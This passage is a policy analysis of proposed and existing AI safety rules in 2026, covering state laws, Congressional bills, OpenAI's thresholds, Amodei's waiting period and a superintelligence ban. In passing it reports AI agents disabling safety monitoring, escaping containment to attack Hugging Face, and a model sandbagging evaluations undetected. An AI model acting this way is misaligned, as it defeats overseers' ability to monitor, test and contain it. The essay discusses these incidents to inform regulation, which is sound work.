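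California's law, SB 53, hasn't visibly driven investment away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that found the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the country. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most exposed to the law. This is weak evidence, since investors who tolerate a light law might still leave if it were stricter.

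Anyone assessing any harm from the AI Act has to separate it from the effects of Europe's privacy and competition rules, which affect many of the same products. Critics of European regulation often point to products that arrive there late or not at all. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from Europe a version of its Llama model that could process images. But its main complaint was about data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until the following year.

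### Federal attempts to override the states

The state laws may not last long enough for anyone to measure their effects. In late 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, it puts pressure on states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York passed the RAISE Act despite it. Illinois followed seven months later. Bonta's office says California has opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI.

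Since then the states have added to their laws. In the autumn, California created a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note. Newsom also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but that order doesn't give the state a switch or the authority to use one. The White House has kept to voluntary measures, including a June scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release.

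A federal law could displace these state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports, and New York's act contains a similar provision, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Congress could therefore easily replace both states' reporting rules with a national one. Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress in September asking it to regulate large models and their developers. But a federal law might also remove the state duties without replacing them. If Congress did that before 2028, Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit had taken place.

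## The rules now proposed and what each assumes about the tools

Congress has proposals to replace the state laws, add to them or go much further. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote.

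Trump, however, suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules for AI, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Existing law, shared thresholds and private standards

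The least binding option is to pass no new laws, as Huang and Trump prefer. This works if all four conditions hold, or if customers and prosecutors correct the lapses in time. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains a better argument for this option than either of them has given. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Even so, a statute that required a particular classifier or monitor could be out of date by the next model.

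OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is stricter but binds nobody yet. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The companies' own safety frameworks rest on this second idea. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes them as promises to delay a model if the required protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help.

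Shared thresholds would make it easier for a company to be cautious, since it loses less by stopping at one if its rivals stop there too. The proposal doesn't assume that today's tools work well enough. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor their models. A week earlier, Pachocki had called for agreement on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold, according to the Turkish news channel A News. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Without an enforcer, a company that expects its rivals to ignore a threshold has little reason to respect it.

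The thresholds also need a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies divide text differently. If a model gives a word a 1 in 16 chance, its perplexity on that word is 16 when the word counts as one piece, but 4 when it counts as two equally predictable pieces.

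Companies could correct for this by measuring per character and agreeing on a test text. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a weakness that Pachocki admits and that is harder to fix. Two models could have the same score even if one is much better at breaking into networks. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they depend on the company's internal code.

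An independent body could settle questions like these. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes a written standard for frontier laboratories and a corps of auditors to verify that each one follows it. He is a law professor at Berkeley and thinks the companies already have serious internal procedures but lack an independent check on them. He therefore largely takes the first two conditions for granted and wants to repair the fourth.

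His precedent is accounting, where the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee operated as a club for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the people writing the standards worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

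This history supports the board's design better than it supports doing without a statute. The profession gave up control because a public regulator insisted, and companies in those jurisdictions must follow the standards. An AI board with no such backing could end up like the chemical industry, where auditors certified procedures that never required a particular result.

Gadinis avoids proposing a federal agency because the president would control it. He writes that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* put every agency except the Federal Reserve under the White House, so Trump could dismiss an AI regulator at will. The same objection applies to all the stronger proposals. It's a good reason to divide regulatory powers, for instance by letting courts review any decision to block a model, but a weaker reason not to create them.

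### The bills in Congress

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, resembles the Illinois law. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Under that draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation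 in California.

Companies would still write their own safety plans. The bill therefore assumes the plans are good enough, and mainly gives outsiders a way to check that companies follow them.

The bill introduced in July would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to Trahan's office. Lau and colleagues report that she has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. As of their 1 December report, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In September he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

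In mid-September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a different bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test a company's products. The negotiators were also discussing whether to let the government block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators were still debating the terms, and Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable".

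Unlike the House bill, a duty of care doesn't make the developer's own plan the standard, and the power to block releases would let officials act when a company won't. But that power, like the EU's power to withdraw a model, would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November extends the rules to models that stay inside the company. He wants Congress to build legislation on five principles, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarise:

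1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations test the models, and a regulator can ban the release of one that is too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model helps to improve later ones.
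5. The government can block training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up.

The first three rules would help outsiders check on companies, and the last two would make companies hold back when doing so is expensive. Amodei assumes that present tools can become adequate for future models if developers have more time, not that they are adequate already. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

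David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $500 million. Sacks adds that the plan doesn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use, as VandeHei and Allen report.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already proposed avoiding most of these problems by regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, rather than particular models or uses. American law regulates financial firms and insurers in much the same way. A hospital that adapted a small model for its own records would then have no obligations to the regulator. This exemption addresses Sacks's concern about costs, but it leaves a gap because people can download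 some smaller models and remove any guardrails.

It doesn't settle whether the large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block a dangerous model unless the model posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This gives Sacks better grounds for suspicion than the essay does, although it looks more like a company avoiding rules than one trying to burden its rivals. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which seems a fair test.

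thezvi supports risk reports but can't see how to specify one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. There is a similar difficulty with the power to block. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Business Standard that Amodei himself concedes the necessary capability measures are still in development. Until they exist, Desai says, nobody can enforce a block on models above a threshold. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think the problem is deeper, because scientists don't know how to determine reliably how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

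In the meantime, a regulator could use computing power as a cruder measure, since it is much easier to count than capability. Amodei's June proposal used it to decide which models need testing. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed limit will gradually get worse at identifying the models that need testing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to start preparing now because they think their preferred form of pacing will otherwise be impossible. They are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, so they recommend steps that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never arrived.

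### How a waiting period would work

The fourth principle partly avoids the measurement problem because it limits time instead of capability. As Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes it, the rule would impose a waiting period on a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that period, nobody could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait considerably. Models can't yet build their successors without people, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

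Suppose a company's next model would take 12 months to build with the help of its old model, but only six with a new one that doubles the speed of research. (These figures are invented.) If the company must wait 90 days before using the new model for research, it works at the old speed for three months and completes a quarter of the job. The rest takes four and a half months at the new speed. The next model arrives after seven and a half months, six weeks later than it would have without the wait.

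If the new model made research ten times as fast, the job would take about five weeks without the rule and nearly four months with it. The rule therefore delays research only a little while AI gives modest help, but much more if progress starts to accelerate rapidly. A company could complete only about four rounds of self-improvement a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait, however fast research became.

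Four such jumps a year could still be more than anyone can evaluate properly. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei can reply that the agency could extend the wait, but the rule would then depend on the agency's judgement and its willingness to act on it.

The regulator would have to decide which models trigger the waiting period. If it compared each model with the one before, a company could make five small improvements, none large enough to count, and never have to wait. It would do better to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period. Either method requires an accurate score for capability. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, so a model could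 appear less capable than it is.

The rule also needs to specify when the clock starts. In Anthropic's voluntary version, it starts when training ends, but a checkpoint saved halfway through training may already be better than any model the company has used before. Unless the rule covered checkpoints, researchers could start using one immediately and wait until later to declare the model finished.

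The regulator then has to say which work is forbidden. Amodei wrote in June that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. A model that repairs a data-processing tool may speed up the next training run as a side effect. A company could also train its next model on the new model's answers without using the new model as a researcher. Safety research is the hardest case because the best available model might be the most useful for it, and a better training method can make a model both safer and more capable.

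To check all this, inspectors would need records of which model ran, for whom, on which code and with how much computing power. Embedded evaluators could compare the records with what researchers were doing. The company would have to protect the records from the model as well as its staff, since OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring twice in October. It would also have to know where every copy of the model was running, and OpenAI announced a new system for tracking AI workloads only in November.

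If the safeguards are still inadequate when the 90 days end, Amodei's wording allows the agency to extend the wait, so the company can apparently go ahead unless the agency acts. This is manageable if inspectors have found a particular fault, because they can extend the wait until the company repairs it. It's much harder if they can't tell whether the model is safe, perhaps because it recognises their tests. They may learn nothing new from another 90 days of the same tests.

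OpenAI's threshold principle would treat that case differently, because it requires the developer to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before it proceeds. A law could combine the two ideas by using the wait for testing and requiring the developer to prove at the end that its safeguards are sufficient. Congress would have to state this clearly, because a developer that never proved its case would be banned indefinitely from using the model for AI research and would probably sue.

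During the wait, a company could still test the model, sell it or use it for other work. The wait would not have prevented the July attack, which began in a cybersecurity test.

### Government standards and a ban

Some critics don't want companies to write any of the rules. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government set mandatory safety standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the coalition also called for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, likewise considers self-regulation insufficient, and writes in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* of the need to ensure that laboratories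 decide in the public interest.

A federal regulator with this job would not have to trust a company's motives or accept a weak safety plan. But its officials would have to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient, which developers themselves find difficult. In June Amodei proposed the FAA as a model, and the FAA has decades of evidence about why aircraft fail. An AI regulator would begin with far less, and would have to compete with very rich companies for staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, already works with developers voluntarily. The June House draft offered it $300 million over three years, less than half of 1% of what Anthropic raised in November.

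The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that several current employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass.

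Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as being forced to dissolve and stop doing business for good. After OpenAI's summer pause but before the longer delays of the autumn, Sanders's office argued that developers had promised to halt if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but had taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise.

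The ban assumes that no tool will control a superintelligence, so the only safe course is not to build one. It still depends on measuring what systems can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say current models already do. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. The choice of wording could decide whether products now on sale are legal, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any that were not.

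Inspectors would also have to predict a model's abilities before its developer finished it, because a test for superintelligence could detect one only after it had been built. Tracking computing power and energy use, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, could reveal a very large training run but not what the resulting model could do.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The bill addresses this concern by directing the United States to seek international agreements. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he'd accept an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Sanders disagree mostly about whether other countries can be persuaded, but if he wouldn't, they disagree about whether the technology should exist.

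| Proposal, from least to most binding | What it takes for granted | Failure it would repair | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | All four conditions, with customers and courts correcting lapses | None | Federal policy |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Rivals can agree on a measure and will respect it | Caution costs too much; safeguards lag behind capability | Company proposal without an enforcer |
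| Gadinis's standards board | The tools exist and mostly work | Outsiders can't check | Academic proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies' own plans are adequate | Outsiders can't check | House bill under revision |
| Senate duty of care | Officials and courts can recognise reasonable care | Companies don't use their tools; outsiders can't check | Under negotiation in September |
| Amodei's five principles | The tools will work if developers have more time | Tools lag behind; caution costs too much; outsiders can't check | Outline for legislation |
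| Standards set by government | Officials can recognise a sufficient safeguard | Companies set themselves easy rules | Request to the Senate |
| Ban on superintelligence | Inspectors can recognise it before anyone finishes it | The tools don't work | Bill with long odds |

### China and models beyond reach

InfoCom notes that Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. This argument is strongest against rules that slow only American companies. Amodei would protect the American lead through other measures rather than through lighter rules. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and make it harder to steal or distil American models. In November, members of Congress were trying to add several such measures to the annual defence bill.

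The administration has not been very consistent about protecting America's lead over China. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If protecting the lead justifies leaving American laboratories unregulated, it should also justify refusing to license those sales.

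Chip controls can't do much about models people can already download. American law could require tests before a domestic company publishes its weights, but no regulator could recall the published copies or stop a foreign company from publishing its own. Unless the law also delayed open releases, they would defeat the waiting period, because every competitor could use the model for research immediately. None of the proposals fully solves these problems. Fist and colleagues recommend technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other, along with better defences against AI-driven disruption. The defences would help no matter who built the model, and they don't require anyone's cooperation.

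### What a law can add to a safeguard

A law can make companies use a safeguard they already have. For example, a rule requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for every run in which a model used tools would have covered OpenAI's July test runs and required no new research.

A law can also give inspectors a right of entry, so they don't need the developer's invitation, and it can impose the same burden on every competitor it covers at the same time. Companies can't easily arrange this themselves because, as Amodei acknowledged in September, some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

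A law can't supply a safeguard that nobody has invented. Congress could order developers to prove that a model would behave well even if it didn't detect that it was being tested, but the order wouldn't give them a method. They would probably certify compliance using whatever method they had. A firm deadline might encourage them to find a better one. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts in car emissions that manufacturers didn't yet know how to make, and catalytic converters followed within a few years. But engineers could measure exhaust to tell whether they had succeeded, while researchers have no comparably direct measure of whether a model is aligned.

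Where no adequate safeguard exists, a law can only restrict what companies build or use. A waiting period restricts them for a few months, a threshold restricts them until the developer has better evidence, and a ban restricts them permanently. Even these restrictions need some working tools. A company that must keep a new model out of its research still has to contain the model and protect its weights from theft, because a waiting period has no effect on a stolen copy. Engineers understand containment and security much better than alignment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from containment that OpenAI had repaired only days earlier.
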